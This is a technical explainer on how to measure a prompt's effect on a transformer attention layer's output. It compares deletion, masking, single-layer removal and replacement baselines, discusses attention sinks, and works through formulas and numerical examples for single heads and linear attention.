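# Measuring how much a prompt changes an attention layer's output in a transformer

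## What does an attention layer compute, and what does it mean to compare it with and without a prompt?

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer's attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so any effect a prompt has on a later prediction must pass through them. One way to measure a prompt's influence is therefore to compute an attention layer's output with and without the prompt and take the difference.

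Suppose that a model has to classify a film review as positive or negative. The text ends with "Sentiment:" and the model predicts the next token. The new review either stands alone or follows five example reviews with their correct labels. Here, "prompt" means only the text whose influence we want to measure, which is the five examples, although in everyday speech it would include the new review too. If the examples improve the classification, this is called in-context learning, because the model adapts to information in its input without changing its weights (the numbers it acquired in training). Fine-tuning would instead continue the training on the same five examples, which would change the weights.

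### One token through a block

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of *d* numbers. In the original 2017 transformer *d* was 512, and in today's large models it is in the thousands. A stack of blocks then revises each vector. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives 12 to 96 blocks as typical, with more in some recent models. Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), and both add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all layers so far, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has its own stream.

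The colon after "Sentiment" is the last token before the prediction. When its vector *x* reaches a block, the block makes a normalised copy by subtracting the mean of the entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and offset. (Many newer models use RMSNorm, a variant that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.) The copy goes into the attention layer, while *x* itself stays in the stream.

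An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalised vector of every token by three learned matrices, and so obtains three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The colon's query *q* and the key *kⱼ* of token *j* together give a score,

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √dₖ

where the dot is the dot product and *dₖ* is the number of entries in a key. The division keeps the scores from growing so large that the next step runs into numerical trouble. In that next step the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one,

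αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

and the head then adds up the values in those proportions:

z = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

These sums include only the colon and the tokens before it. A causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. Without the mask, the model could copy the next token from its input instead of predicting it. The mask also prevents the new review from changing the internal vectors of the example reviews before it, though the examples can still influence the new review's vectors.

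The layer places the results of all heads end to end and multiplies them by an output matrix, W_O, to get the attention output, a vector *a* of *d* numbers. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that multiplying each head's result by its own slice of W_O and adding the products gives the same vector. Because the attention output is a sum with one term per head, it makes sense to ask how much of an effect comes from a particular head.

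The block now adds *a* to *x*, normalises the sum and passes it to the MLP:

t = x + a

h = t + MLP(Norm(t)), with MLP(u) = ReLU(uW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector *h* moves on to the next block. After the last block, a normalisation and one more matrix turn the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns these scores into probabilities, including those of "positive" and "negative".

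Real models vary in design. The 2017 transformer normalised after each layer rather than before it. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes blocks of the kind that Google's Gemma models use. These blocks normalise both before and after the MLP, and they have a gated MLP, in which two matrices process the same input in parallel. The comparison with and without a prompt works for all of these designs, but the exact formulas differ.

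### Why the prompt has to pass through attention

Of these steps, only attention takes input from other token positions. Normalisation, the MLP and the additions to the stream each work on one position at a time. Elhage and colleagues describe the limiting case of a "zero-layer" transformer, which embeds a token and converts the result straight into a prediction. At best, such a model can learn which token tends to follow which. Five example reviews would not change its prediction after the colon, because that prediction depends only on the colon.

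In the first block of a full model, the colon starts from the same vector *x* with and without the examples, provided that the experimenter keeps its position code the same. Attention adds *a* in one case and *a′* in the other. The MLP is a fixed function, so if *a* and *a′* were identical, the block's result at the colon would be too. If they differ, the MLP can enlarge or shrink the difference. It can also erase parts of it, because a hidden unit whose input is below zero in both cases outputs zero in both.

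In higher layers, *x* itself depends on the prompt. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* that a token's initial embedding carries no context, and that the residual stream accumulates context through the attention layers below. In the second block, the colon can draw on the example reviews directly. It can also draw on them indirectly, through the words of the new review, whose vectors took in information from the examples in the first block. On this indirect path, information still moves between tokens only through attention. Methods of removing a prompt differ in whether they hold *x* fixed or let it change, so a measurement at a higher layer has to specify which it does.

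The standard design may give value vectors more context than they need. He and colleagues trained small 12-layer models in which some layers reused the first layer's value vectors, which depend only on the identity of each token. When the last four layers reused them, the error on unseen text fell slightly, from 0.854 to 0.849 bits per byte. When all twelve layers did, it rose to 0.872. In the model with four modified layers, a head in one of those layers takes the same value vector from the word "dull" in an example review whatever the surrounding words are, and those words affect only the attention weights. However, the models were trained with this constraint from the start, so the result does not establish that values in the deep layers of an ordinary model are independent of context.

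### The difference vector

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, define the quantity at the centre of the comparison as

δ = A(C, x) − A(C∖Y, x)

Here *C* is the whole context, *Y* is the part to remove, C∖Y is the rest of the context, and *x* now stands for the query token, the token at whose position we read the output. *A* is the attention layer's output at that position. In the review case, *C* contains the five examples and the new review, and the query token is the colon. *Y* is only the five examples, so the new review is present in both terms.

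The outputs are subtracted entry by entry. If the output had only two entries, say (0.9, 0.2) with the examples and (0.3, 0.4) without them, the difference vector would be (0.6, −0.2). Its length, about 0.63, is how far the examples moved the output, and its direction is the direction of that movement. Two sets of examples could move the output equally far in opposite directions, and reporting only the length would miss this. The length and direction depend on how much weight the prompt receives and on how its values differ from those of the remaining text.

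Softmax weights always sum to one, so when the examples are removed, their weight passes to the words of the new review. The second term therefore lacks the examples' values and also gives the other values more weight than the first term does. Because δ includes both differences, it is not the sum of what the example tokens contributed.

Dherin and colleagues call δ the "context vector" and state that it is an analytical device. The model does not compute it. When a user submits the new review together with the five examples, the model calculates A(C, x) but not A(C∖Y, x), which would require a separate run. The comparison is therefore counterfactual, like asking how a patient would have fared without a drug, except that an experimenter can run the same network on the other input and observe the result.

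Authors draw the boundary of *A* in different places. In their main theorem Dherin and colleagues leave out the residual connection (the addition of the incoming vector), while the extended version in their appendix puts both the residual connection and a layer normalisation inside *A*. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) likewise uses "attention block" for attention, residual connection and normalisation together. Whether this matters depends on the incoming vector. If it is the same vector *x* in both cases, it cancels:

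(x + a) − (x + a′) = a − a′

The attention output is *a*, before the residual addition, so a measurement that includes the layer's input *x* doesn't isolate it. If earlier layers have made the input differ between the two runs, subtracting *x′* + *a′* from *x* + *a* gives (*x* − *x′*) + (*a* − *a′*), and the first bracket contains effects from those layers. If the model normalises after the addition, even an identical *x* doesn't cancel exactly, because each sum is scaled differently. Percentages are affected even more, because when *x* is much longer than *a*, a change that is large relative to *a* can be negligible relative to *x* + *a*.

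### Weights, outputs and predictions

Attention weights are the most familiar internal quantity because researchers often display them as a heat map over the text. They show which tokens a head draws from, but not how much each token contributes to the output. Elhage and colleagues treat the choice of tokens from which a head moves information as separable from the information it moves. Token j contributes αⱼvⱼ, its weight times its value vector, so a large weight on a short value vector adds little to the output. For example, a token with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.2.

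This is common in practice. Many heads place most of their weight on an uninformative token, often the first in the sequence, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models the first token frequently receives the highest attention in 98% of heads. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that in LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma models the sink's value vector is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical value vector in the same head. Someone who judged the example reviews by their attention weights could therefore conclude that the model nearly ignored them, when much of the remaining weight went to a token that adds almost nothing to the output.

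Sinks can't simply be discounted either, because similar attention weights can accompany a small or a large contribution to the output. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines models that take images as well as text. In one group of models, sinks within the image received 29% to 77% of the attention that went to the image, but their contribution was only 3% to 16% of the length of the full output. Removing it left the output pointing in almost the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.98 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). In Gemma-4, sinks with a similar pattern of weights supplied most of the output, and removing their contribution lowered the cosine to between 0.02 and 0.67.

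Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020 and 2021 to measure each token's contribution by putting its vector through the layer's own transformations and taking the length of the result. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* builds on this approach. The approach is a clear improvement on raw weights, but it still scores tokens one by one, and contributions that point in opposite directions partly cancel when the head adds them up. The difference vector avoids this problem because it is computed from the finished outputs.

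A change in the attention output may not change the prediction. The MLP, all the later blocks and the conversion into probabilities come after the attention layer, and any of them can amplify or cancel the difference. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP units remove information that earlier layers wrote into the residual stream. The final softmax can also shrink the difference. If the model already gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 for the new review without the five examples, adding them may change many internal vectors considerably but can raise that probability by at most 0.01.

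The answer shows whether the examples helped. It is easy to read and is what the user cares about, but it doesn't show which layers and heads carried the effect. The course slides *Intro to Interpretability* (2025) note that methods that trace an answer back to input tokens also leave the mechanism unexplained. Measuring inside the model can locate the effect, and it can detect an influence that leaves the answer unchanged.

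## How is the "without the prompt" case produced?

The experimenter has to choose how to produce the "without the prompt" output, and different methods give different results for the same prompt, model and layer. In the film-review case, the experimenter can delete the five examples and run the model again, hide them from a single layer, or replace them with other text.

### Deleting the prompt and running the model again

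The most direct procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the full text and store the attention output at the query token in every layer.
2. Delete the prompt's tokens and run the same model on the remaining text.
3. Store the attention outputs at the same token again and subtract them, layer by layer, from those of the first run.

The re-run difference is the difference between the layer's outputs in the two runs. In the second run, the model processes only the new review and "Sentiment:". This removes all the effects of the examples, including their indirect effects through the words of the new review. The re-run difference at layer 20 therefore includes changes that began in layers 1 to 19.

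Masking the examples gives nearly the same result as deleting them. The examples stay in the text, but the experimenter sets every later token's attention scores for them to minus infinity in every layer, just as the causal mask does for future tokens. The examples then cannot influence anything after them. The only difference from deletion is that the later tokens have different position numbers.

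### Removing the prompt from one layer

The other main procedure leaves the earlier layers alone:

1. Run the model on the full text. At layer *l*, store the query token's incoming vector and the keys and values of all tokens.
2. Discard the keys and values of the prompt's tokens.
3. Compute the query token's attention output from its stored vector and the remaining keys and values. The softmax now runs over fewer tokens, so their weights again sum to one.
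4. Subtract this output from the original one.

This gives the same-input difference, which requires only one run of the model. It amounts to masking the examples for one token in one layer, and it measures their direct effect on that layer's output.

The two procedures can give very different results. Suppose layer 5 copies label information from the examples into the colon's vector, and layer 20 places no weight on the examples. The same-input difference at layer 20 is then zero. The re-run difference may still be large, because the information from layer 5 changes the colon's query and thus which words of the new review the colon attends to.

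### How the two differences are related

Let *P* stand for the states of the prompt's tokens as they arrive at a layer, *R* for those of the other remaining tokens, and *x* for that of the query token. A prime marks the states in the run after deletion. The re-run difference is then

A(P, R, x) − A(R′, x′)

Adding and subtracting A(R, x) splits it into two parts:

re-run difference = [A(P, R, x) − A(R, x)] + [A(R, x) − A(R′, x′)]

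The first bracket is the same-input difference. If deletion leaves only the query token, *R* is empty and the second bracket is A(x) − A(x′), the change caused by the query token entering the layer in a different state. With a longer question, the other words also enter in different states, and the second bracket includes the effect of those differences.

In the earlier example, the layer's output was (0.9, 0.2) with the examples and (0.3, 0.4) without them. If the second output comes from a new run after the examples are deleted, the re-run difference is (0.6, −0.2), with a length of 0.63. If the output is (0.7, 0.5) when only this layer loses the examples, the same-input difference is (0.2, −0.3), with a length of 0.36. The re-run difference minus the same-input difference is (0.4, 0.1), which comes from the changed incoming states.

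At the first layer, the second bracket is zero if the position codes stay the same. From the second layer on, the two differences generally differ in value, and the right one to use depends on the question. The re-run difference is suited to asking how the layer would have behaved if the user had not supplied the examples, while the same-input difference is suited to asking what this particular layer read from them.

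### The version in the multi-layer theorems

Dherin and colleagues and *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* both prove that changing the MLP weights can reproduce the prompt's effect in a whole stack of blocks, and both use the same-input difference. Their proofs go block by block. Once the changed weights make the first block's output equal to its full-text output, the second block receives the same vector in both cases, and the argument repeats. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* notes that these intermediate vectors differ from those in an unmodified run without the context. Therefore, except at the first layer, a difference vector from the theorems can't replace one obtained by deleting the prompt.

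The same paper turns its proof into a recording procedure:

1. Run the unchanged model on the full text. After each block, store the query token's vector as that block's target.
2. Start again from the query token's embedding, this time with the shortened text.
3. At the current block, compute the attention output from the shortened text and find the weight change that makes the block's output equal to the stored target.
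4. Apply the change and run the block.
5. Pass the result to the next block and repeat steps 3 and 4 up to the last block.
6. Return the changed weights of all blocks.

In exact arithmetic, the result of step 4 equals the stored target. In practice, rounding makes it slightly different, and the procedure passes the actual result to the next block so that block's weight change can correct the error. Someone who wants only the difference vectors can skip the weight changes and feed each attention layer the stored full-text vector directly.

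The paper focuses on the case where the shortened text contains only the query token. The softmax then covers a single token, so every head gives that token a weight of one. The "without" term is therefore the token's own value vectors multiplied by W_O, whatever its queries and keys are. This baseline is mathematically simple, but it is an unusual state for heads that normally spread their weight over a long text or place it on an attention sink.

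### Questions with several tokens

If the experimenter drops the examples' keys and values at layer 10, information about the examples can still reach the colon through the word "dull", whose representation picked it up at an earlier layer. The output "without" the examples is then still affected by them, and the same-input difference does not include that effect.

One remedy is to take the review's keys and values from the run after deletion while keeping the colon's vector from the full run. The difference A(P, R, x) − A(R′, x) then includes both what the layer reads directly from the examples and what it reads through the words of the review. However, this combines a query from one run with keys and values from another, which the model never does on its own, so the heads' responses may reveal little about their normal behaviour.

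The theorems don't remove the difficulty. Dherin and colleagues let any remaining token be the query token, so their result also applies to "dull". But "dull" and the colon need different weight changes, as Innocenti and Achour (2025) make explicit in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, and an ordinary run uses the same weights at every position.

The same problem arises when a model generates an answer of several tokens. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* reports that a naive use of its weight changes fails in this case, because the attention values of the newly generated tokens interfere. In its experiments, the procedure therefore restarts for every new token and treats the prompt and all tokens generated so far as the context to remove. This makes the comparison exact, but it removes the generated tokens as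 well as the prompt.

### Shifted positions

Deleting the examples also shifts the tokens after them to earlier positions. If the examples take up 200 tokens, the colon at position 240 moves to position 40. The effect of this shift depends on how the model encodes positions.

With absolute encodings, as in the 2017 transformer, the model adds a vector for the position number to each token's embedding. Moving the colon from position 240 to 40 therefore changes the vector that enters the first block, and the two differences no longer agree even there. Part of the re-run difference reflects this move rather than the content of the examples.

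Rotary encodings, which most current language models use, rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. The score of the token at position *j* for the query at position *i* becomes

sᵢⱼ = qᵢᵀ R(j − i) kⱼ / √dₖ

where *R* is a rotation matrix (not the remaining tokens above) that depends only on the distance between the two positions. If the deleted examples stood at the beginning, all distances within the new review stay the same, and so do the first block's scores before the softmax. If an instruction preceded the examples, deletion brings the instruction 200 positions closer to the colon and its scores change.

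The experimenter can avoid the shift by keeping the original position numbers, as masking does. The same-input procedure doesn't cause a shift because it never moves a token.

### When an ordinary token becomes the first token

Attention sinks cause a larger distortion. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so they fall on the sink when no other token scores highly. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found sinks throughout the autoregressive models it examined, including small ones. It found none in models of up to one billion parameters that used sigmoid attention without normalisation, where the weights need not sum to one.

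Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token, a marker that many models insert before the text. The BOS token has the shortest value vector in that head, so the head adds very little to the residual stream when it attends there. Heads that use the BOS token as a sink, giving it most of their attention, are more common in larger models. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that give the BOS token an average weight of at least 0.8 rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 78% at 405 billion.

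If the examples include the first token, deleting them makes another token the first. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, trace how that token becomes a sink. The causal mask lets it attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector, whereas later tokens average over several different ones. Averaging shortens the result. If all value vectors have length one and the same cosine α with a common direction, the expected squared length of the output is

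α² + (1 − α²) Σⱼ pⱼ²

where the *pⱼ* are the attention weights. For the first token this equals 1. For a token that spreads its weight evenly over ten tokens, with α² = 0.3, it is 0.37. In Llama-3.1-8B without the BOS token, Peng and colleagues measured a length of 0.87 at the first position in the first block and 0.59 at position 64. The MLPs of the first two blocks amplify this signal into a very long vector whose direction is nearly the same for all inputs, and heads in the later layers attend to it.

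Masking can also create a sink, even if the tokens keep their old position numbers. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that when the token at index 10 in Llama-2 was blocked from attending to any earlier token, it immediately became a new sink. The first word of the new review is in the same situation if the mask hides everything before it.

How much this matters depends on the model and on whether the BOS token is also removed. Peng and colleagues counted the heads that give the first position a weight above 0.3. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the BOS token lowered their share from 93.7% to 89.4%, but from the third block on it stayed at about 95% because another token had taken over the role. In Mistral-7B the share fell from 87.5% to 1.9%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's sliding-window attention, in which each token attends to only a limited stretch of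 preceding text, so the BOS token is soon out of range. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) separated the token from its position by swapping the BOS token with the token at position 16. The BOS token remained a sink at its new position, yet the sink measure for the first position in Llama-2-7B fell only from 0.93 to 0.92.

Losing the sink harms some models much more than others. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with the BOS token always first. Removing the token after training eliminated the sink and raised the loss (prediction error, where lower is better) from 2.69 to 7.56. If such a model were re-run without its BOS token, the difference in output would mostly measure the damage from removing that token. In a test on short texts, Peng and colleagues found that Mistral-7B had a slightly lower loss without the BOS token (2.39) than with it (2.44).

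Deleting the prompt can change which token is the attention sink, and this affects the difference vector even if the examples are irrelevant. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows that a head with all its weight on a sink adds the same vector to every token. If deletion replaces one sink with another, that head's output changes by the difference between the two sinks' value vectors. In the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B this change may be small, because the vectors of different first tokens end up pointing in nearly the same direction. But if "Dull" opens the new review and becomes the sink, the amplified sink vector largely masks the word's own meaning, and the model may lose a clue about the review.

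The same-input procedure has a different problem, which is that it can produce a large difference vector even when a head took almost nothing from the examples. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its weight to the prompt's first token, 0.02 to the rest of the prompt and 0.08 to the new review. If the experimenter removes the whole prompt from that layer, the review's weights grow by a factor of 12.5. No token in the review can replace the first token as the attention sink, because the review's keys come from the full run, where the first token had that role. The head, which was nearly inactive in the full run, now adds a full-strength output.

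The simplest precaution for both procedures is to leave the BOS token in place and remove only what follows it. Qwen and Pythia models have no BOS token, as Peng and colleagues note, so the experimenter has to keep some other opening text both with and without the prompt. Even then, the sink may not be a neutral reference point. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites both the view that the sink is a way of doing nothing and a more recent argument that it encodes global information that shapes the output. If the second view is right, the sink's vector could depend on the text, and a kept token that comes after part of the prompt could carry some of the prompt's influence into the "without" case.

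The large models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Newer designs that mix sliding-window and full attention may have sinks in only some layers, so it helps to check which layers have them before removing anything.

### Replacing the prompt with other text

Replacement avoids some of these problems. The experimenter puts a substitute with the same number of tokens in the prompt's place, runs the model again and subtracts. The question's tokens keep their positions, and with a BOS token in front none of them becomes the first token. With several substitutes, the experimenter can subtract the average of their attention outputs:

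A(P, R, x) − (1/n) Σᵢ A(Pᵢ, Rᵢ, xᵢ)

Here *Pᵢ* is the *i*-th substitute, and *Rᵢ* and *xᵢ* are the states of the question's tokens in the run with that substitute. All states come from complete runs, so this is the re-run difference with a different baseline.

The substitute determines what the difference measures. If the substitute is the same five reviews with the labels swapped, the difference shows the effect of the correct labels, because the effects of the shared wording and layout largely cancel. The difference also includes the effect of the film reviews and the "Sentiment:" format if the substitute is a passage about gardening. A difference of zero means only that the two texts had the same effect on the layer, and that effect may be large.

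Neutral text is hard to find. A single filler token repeated 200 times has no obvious content, but *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that repeated tokens significantly change the sink pattern of the attention weights. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's loss on the remaining text rose from 2.66 to 2.93 when they repeated the BOS token eight times instead of using it once. Ordinary text unrelated to the task is probably safer, though it has content of its own.

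Averaging over many substitute texts reduces the influence of any one text, but the average need not resemble any output the model produces. For example, the outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), a shorter vector than either. It therefore helps to report how much the substitutes' outputs differ from each other. If they are as far from each other as they are from the output with the examples, the examples had no distinctive effect on that layer.

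The measured effect also depends on the surrounding text. Barbero and colleagues replaced a single word in a text for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" with "best", and tracked how the other tokens' vectors changed. Those vectors changed much more without the BOS token, because the heads mixed information between tokens more freely. Two laboratories could therefore report quite different effects for the same substitution in the same model if only one kept the BOS token.

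### Whether the residual connection is included

A single paper may include the residual connection in *A* for some blocks and not for others. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* defines *A* as the attention output plus the incoming vector for Gemma's blocks, but leaves out the incoming vector for blocks that run attention and the MLP in parallel. Whether *A* includes the incoming vector matters mainly for re-run differences. In a same-input difference, the incoming vectors are identical and cancel, unless *A* also contains a normalisation after the addition.

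Innocenti and Achour exclude the residual connection from *A* and write it separately. They wanted a formula for every position in the text, and compared the full-text output at position *i* with the output for the query token alone. With the residual connection and without normalisation, the MLP's input changes by

ΔAᵢ + Δzᵢ, where Δzᵢ = (C, x)ᵢ − x

Here (C, x)ᵢ is the incoming vector of the token at position *i*. At the last position, that token is the query token, so the extra term Δzᵢ is zero. At the position of "dull", the formula compares "dull" in the full text with the colon on its own, and Δzᵢ is the difference between the two tokens' incoming vectors. The formula is a correct identity, but it would be a misleading measure of the prompt's influence on "dull". The definition by Dherin and colleagues is better for that purpose because it keeps the same token in both terms and needs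 no extra term.

Innocenti and Achour also objected that Dherin and colleagues' treatment of residual connections fed the MLP only the attention output, without the incoming vector. The objection does not apply to the extended theorem with the residual connection inside *A*, because the incoming vector then reaches the MLP.

The following table compares the procedures.

| Procedure | Question answered | Main distortion |
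|---|---|---|
| Delete the prompt and run the model again | How would this layer's output differ if the prompt had never been there? | Positions shift, and an ordinary token may become the first token and a sink |
| Mask the prompt for all later tokens in all layers | The same, with the original positions | The first token after the mask may still become a sink |
| Drop the prompt's keys and values from one layer | What does this layer take directly from the prompt, given the states that reach it? | Those states already contain the prompt's influence, and removing a sink inflates the weights of other tokens |
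| Replace the prompt with one other text | How does the prompt's effect differ from that of the other text? | The substitute has effects of its own |
| Replace it with many texts and average | How does the prompt's effect differ from that of a typical text of the chosen kind? | The result depends on the choice of texts, and the average may be an output that no text produces |

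## What determines the size and direction of the difference?

For a single attention head, the same-input difference equals the share of attention weight that the prompt receives multiplied by the gap between the average value in the prompt and the average value in the remaining text. This equality is exact because the same-input procedure keeps the query token's state and the remaining keys and values fixed.

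### The formula for one head

Let *P* now be the set of the prompt's tokens and *R* the set of all tokens that remain, including the query token. The softmax divides each exp(sⱼ) by a sum over all tokens, and this sum has two parts:

Z_P = Σ exp(sⱼ) over the tokens in P

Z_R = Σ exp(sⱼ) over the tokens in R

The prompt share is the prompt's part of the total:

λ = Z_P / (Z_P + Z_R)

Each set of tokens also has its own weighted average of value vectors:

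o_prompt = (1/Z_P) Σ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ over the tokens in P

o_rest = (1/Z_R) Σ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ over the tokens in R

Without the prompt, the softmax runs over *R* alone, so the head's output is o_rest. With the prompt, the output is the sum of exp(sⱼ)vⱼ over both sets, divided by Z_P + Z_R. This equals

o = λ o_prompt + (1 − λ) o_rest

and subtracting o_rest gives

δ = λ (o_prompt − o_rest)

The output with the prompt therefore lies on the straight line from o_rest to o_prompt, a fraction λ of the way along. Changing λ alone changes the length of δ but not its direction. The direction depends on the remaining text as much as on the prompt, so the same five example reviews can move a head's output in different directions for different new reviews.

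Written out, the product is λo_prompt − λo_rest, which is what the prompt's tokens add minus what the remaining tokens lose.

The share depends on the number of tokens as well as on their scores. If *n* prompt tokens all have the score *a* and *m* remaining tokens all have the score *b*, then

λ / (1 − λ) = (n/m) exp(a − b)

Suppose the examples take up 200 tokens and the new review with "Sentiment:" takes up 40. If all scores are equal, the examples receive 83% of the weight because they are longer. If each token of the new review scores 2 points higher, the examples' share falls to 40%.

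The difference also depends on whether the attention sink counts as part of the prompt. In the earlier example of a nearly inactive head, λ is 0.92 if the experimenter removes the whole prompt, but only 0.02 if the prompt's first token, the sink, stays. In the first case, o_prompt is close to zero because the sink has a very short value vector, so δ is roughly −0.92 o_rest. This δ is mostly the new review's own output with a minus sign, and it contains almost no information from the examples.

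The formula gives only the same-input part of a re-run difference. The part from changed incoming states comes on top.

### A worked example

Suppose a head attends to only three tokens. The query token has score 0 and value (1, 0). One prompt token has score ln 2 and value (0, 1), and the other has score 0 and value (1, 1).

The exponentials of the scores are 1 for the query token and 2 and 1 for the prompt tokens. Z_P is therefore 3, Z_R is 1 and λ is 0.75. The prompt's own average is

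o_prompt = (2/3)(0, 1) + (1/3)(1, 1) = (1/3, 1)

Without the prompt, the output is (1, 0). With it, the output is

0.75 (1/3, 1) + 0.25 (1, 0) = (0.5, 0.75)

so δ = (−0.5, 0.75), with a length of 0.90.

If both prompt tokens instead have the value (1, 0) and the scores stay the same, the prompt share is still 0.75, but o_prompt and o_rest are both (1, 0), so δ is zero. Attention weight alone therefore does not measure how much the prompt changes the head's output, since here the prompt gets three quarters of the attention and removing it changes nothing.

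The prompt's share of a head's attention, λ, limits how much the prompt can change the head's output. *ForesightKV* (2026) includes a proof that if no value vector is longer than *C*, the change is at most 2Cλ. This follows from the identity, because two averages of such vectors can be at most 2C apart. A head with a tiny prompt share and value vectors of ordinary length therefore can't have a large same-input difference, but a large share doesn't guarantee one.

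The attention weights and the lengths of the value vectors do not together determine δ. If both prompt tokens have the value (−1, 0) instead of (1, 0), the weights and lengths stay the same, but δ becomes (−1.5, 0), which is as long as the limit allows. *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (2026) develops this observation into an impossibility result. Suppose a system discards tokens by a fixed rule that uses only keys, scores and past queries. Adding the same vector to the values of all discarded tokens would change nothing the system has kept, but it would shift the original output by λ times that vector. The system therefore cannot reliably estimate its error from the tokens it kept. Storing the lengths of the discarded values would not help, because those values could be rotated without changing their lengths.

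### From heads to the whole layer

Each head has its own prompt share and its own slice of the output matrix, written W_O^h for head *h*. The difference vector for the layer is

δ = Σₕ W_O^h λₕ (o_prompt,h − o_rest,h)

Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, use the same sum to calculate how removing tokens changes the residual stream.

The layer has no single λ. Averaging the heads' prompt shares gives a head whose output barely affects the residual stream the same weight as one with a strong effect. If a head's slice of W_O doubles the first coordinate and sets the second to zero, the difference (−0.5, 0.75) from the worked example becomes (−1, 0), losing its larger component. Differences from separate heads can also cancel. If the prompt changes one head's contribution to the stream by (0.3, 0) and another's by (−0.3, 0), the layer's difference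 vector is zero.

It is better to compare heads by their differences after the output matrix, because lengths before it are measured in each head's own value space, where a length of 1 can mean something different from one head to another.

### Linear attention

The subtraction of λo_rest comes from the softmax, whose weights must sum to one. Linear attention, an alternative design, has no such constraint. It multiplies each value vector by the dot product of its key with the query and adds up the results. Dherin and colleagues work out this case with a fixed weight of one on the query token's own value:

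A(C, x) = v_x + Σᵢ (kᵢ · q) vᵢ

Removing the chunk *Y* from the context takes away its terms and leaves the others unchanged, so

δ = Σ (k_y · q) v_y = Δ(Y) q, where Δ(Y) = Σ v_y k_yᵀ

and both sums run over the tokens in *Y*. The prompt's contribution is simply added.

If the dot products equal the scores in the worked example, linear attention gives δ = 0.69 (0, 1) + 0 (1, 1) = (0, 0.69). If both prompt tokens have the value (1, 0), δ is (0.69, 0), whereas softmax attention gave zero. If the prompt contains its two tokens twice, with their original scores and values, the length of δ under linear attention doubles from 0.69 to 1.39. Under softmax attention, λ rises from 0.75 to 0.86 and the length of δ from 0.90 to 1.03. More copies can't raise this length above 1.20, the distance between o_prompt and o_rest.

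In linear attention, the matrix Δ(Y) doesn't depend on the query, so an experimenter can calculate it once for the five examples and multiply it by any query to get the difference. This doesn't work in softmax attention, because both λ and o_prompt change nonlinearly with the query. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes this precise for a query token that stands alone. Without a prefix (a set of extra keys and values placed before the text), the head's output is an affine function of the token's vector, meaning a matrix product plus a constant, but adding almost any prefix makes the function non-affine.

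### Removing one token at a time

An experimenter may want to know how much each prompt token contributes to δ. An obvious test is to remove one token, *j*, and keep all the others. The remaining weights grow by a factor of 1/(1 − αⱼ), so the output without the token is

o₋ⱼ = (o − αⱼvⱼ) / (1 − αⱼ)

and the effect of the token is

δⱼ = o − o₋ⱼ = αⱼ/(1 − αⱼ) · (vⱼ − o)

The difference a token makes depends on how far its value vector is from the head's current output. A token whose value vector equals that output has no effect, whatever its attention weight.

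In the worked example, the prompt token with value (0, 1) has weight 0.5 and effect (−0.5, 0.25). The token with value (1, 1) has weight 0.25 and effect (1/6, 1/12). These effects add up to (−1/3, 1/3), but the effect measured by removing both tokens together is (−0.5, 0.75).

The reason is clear from the formula for removing a whole set of tokens, which Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, prove as a lemma. With the signs used here, it is

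δ = Σ αⱼ(vⱼ − o) / (1 − λ), summed over the prompt's tokens

This equals λ(o_prompt − o_rest). It has the same numerators as the one-token formula, but every term is divided by 1 − λ instead of 1 − αⱼ. In the example, the divisor is 0.25 for both tokens when they are removed together, but 0.5 and 0.75 when each is removed alone. If every weight is small, the one-token effects add up to roughly (1 − λ)δ. For a long prompt with a share of 0.9, that sum is only about a tenth of the true difference.

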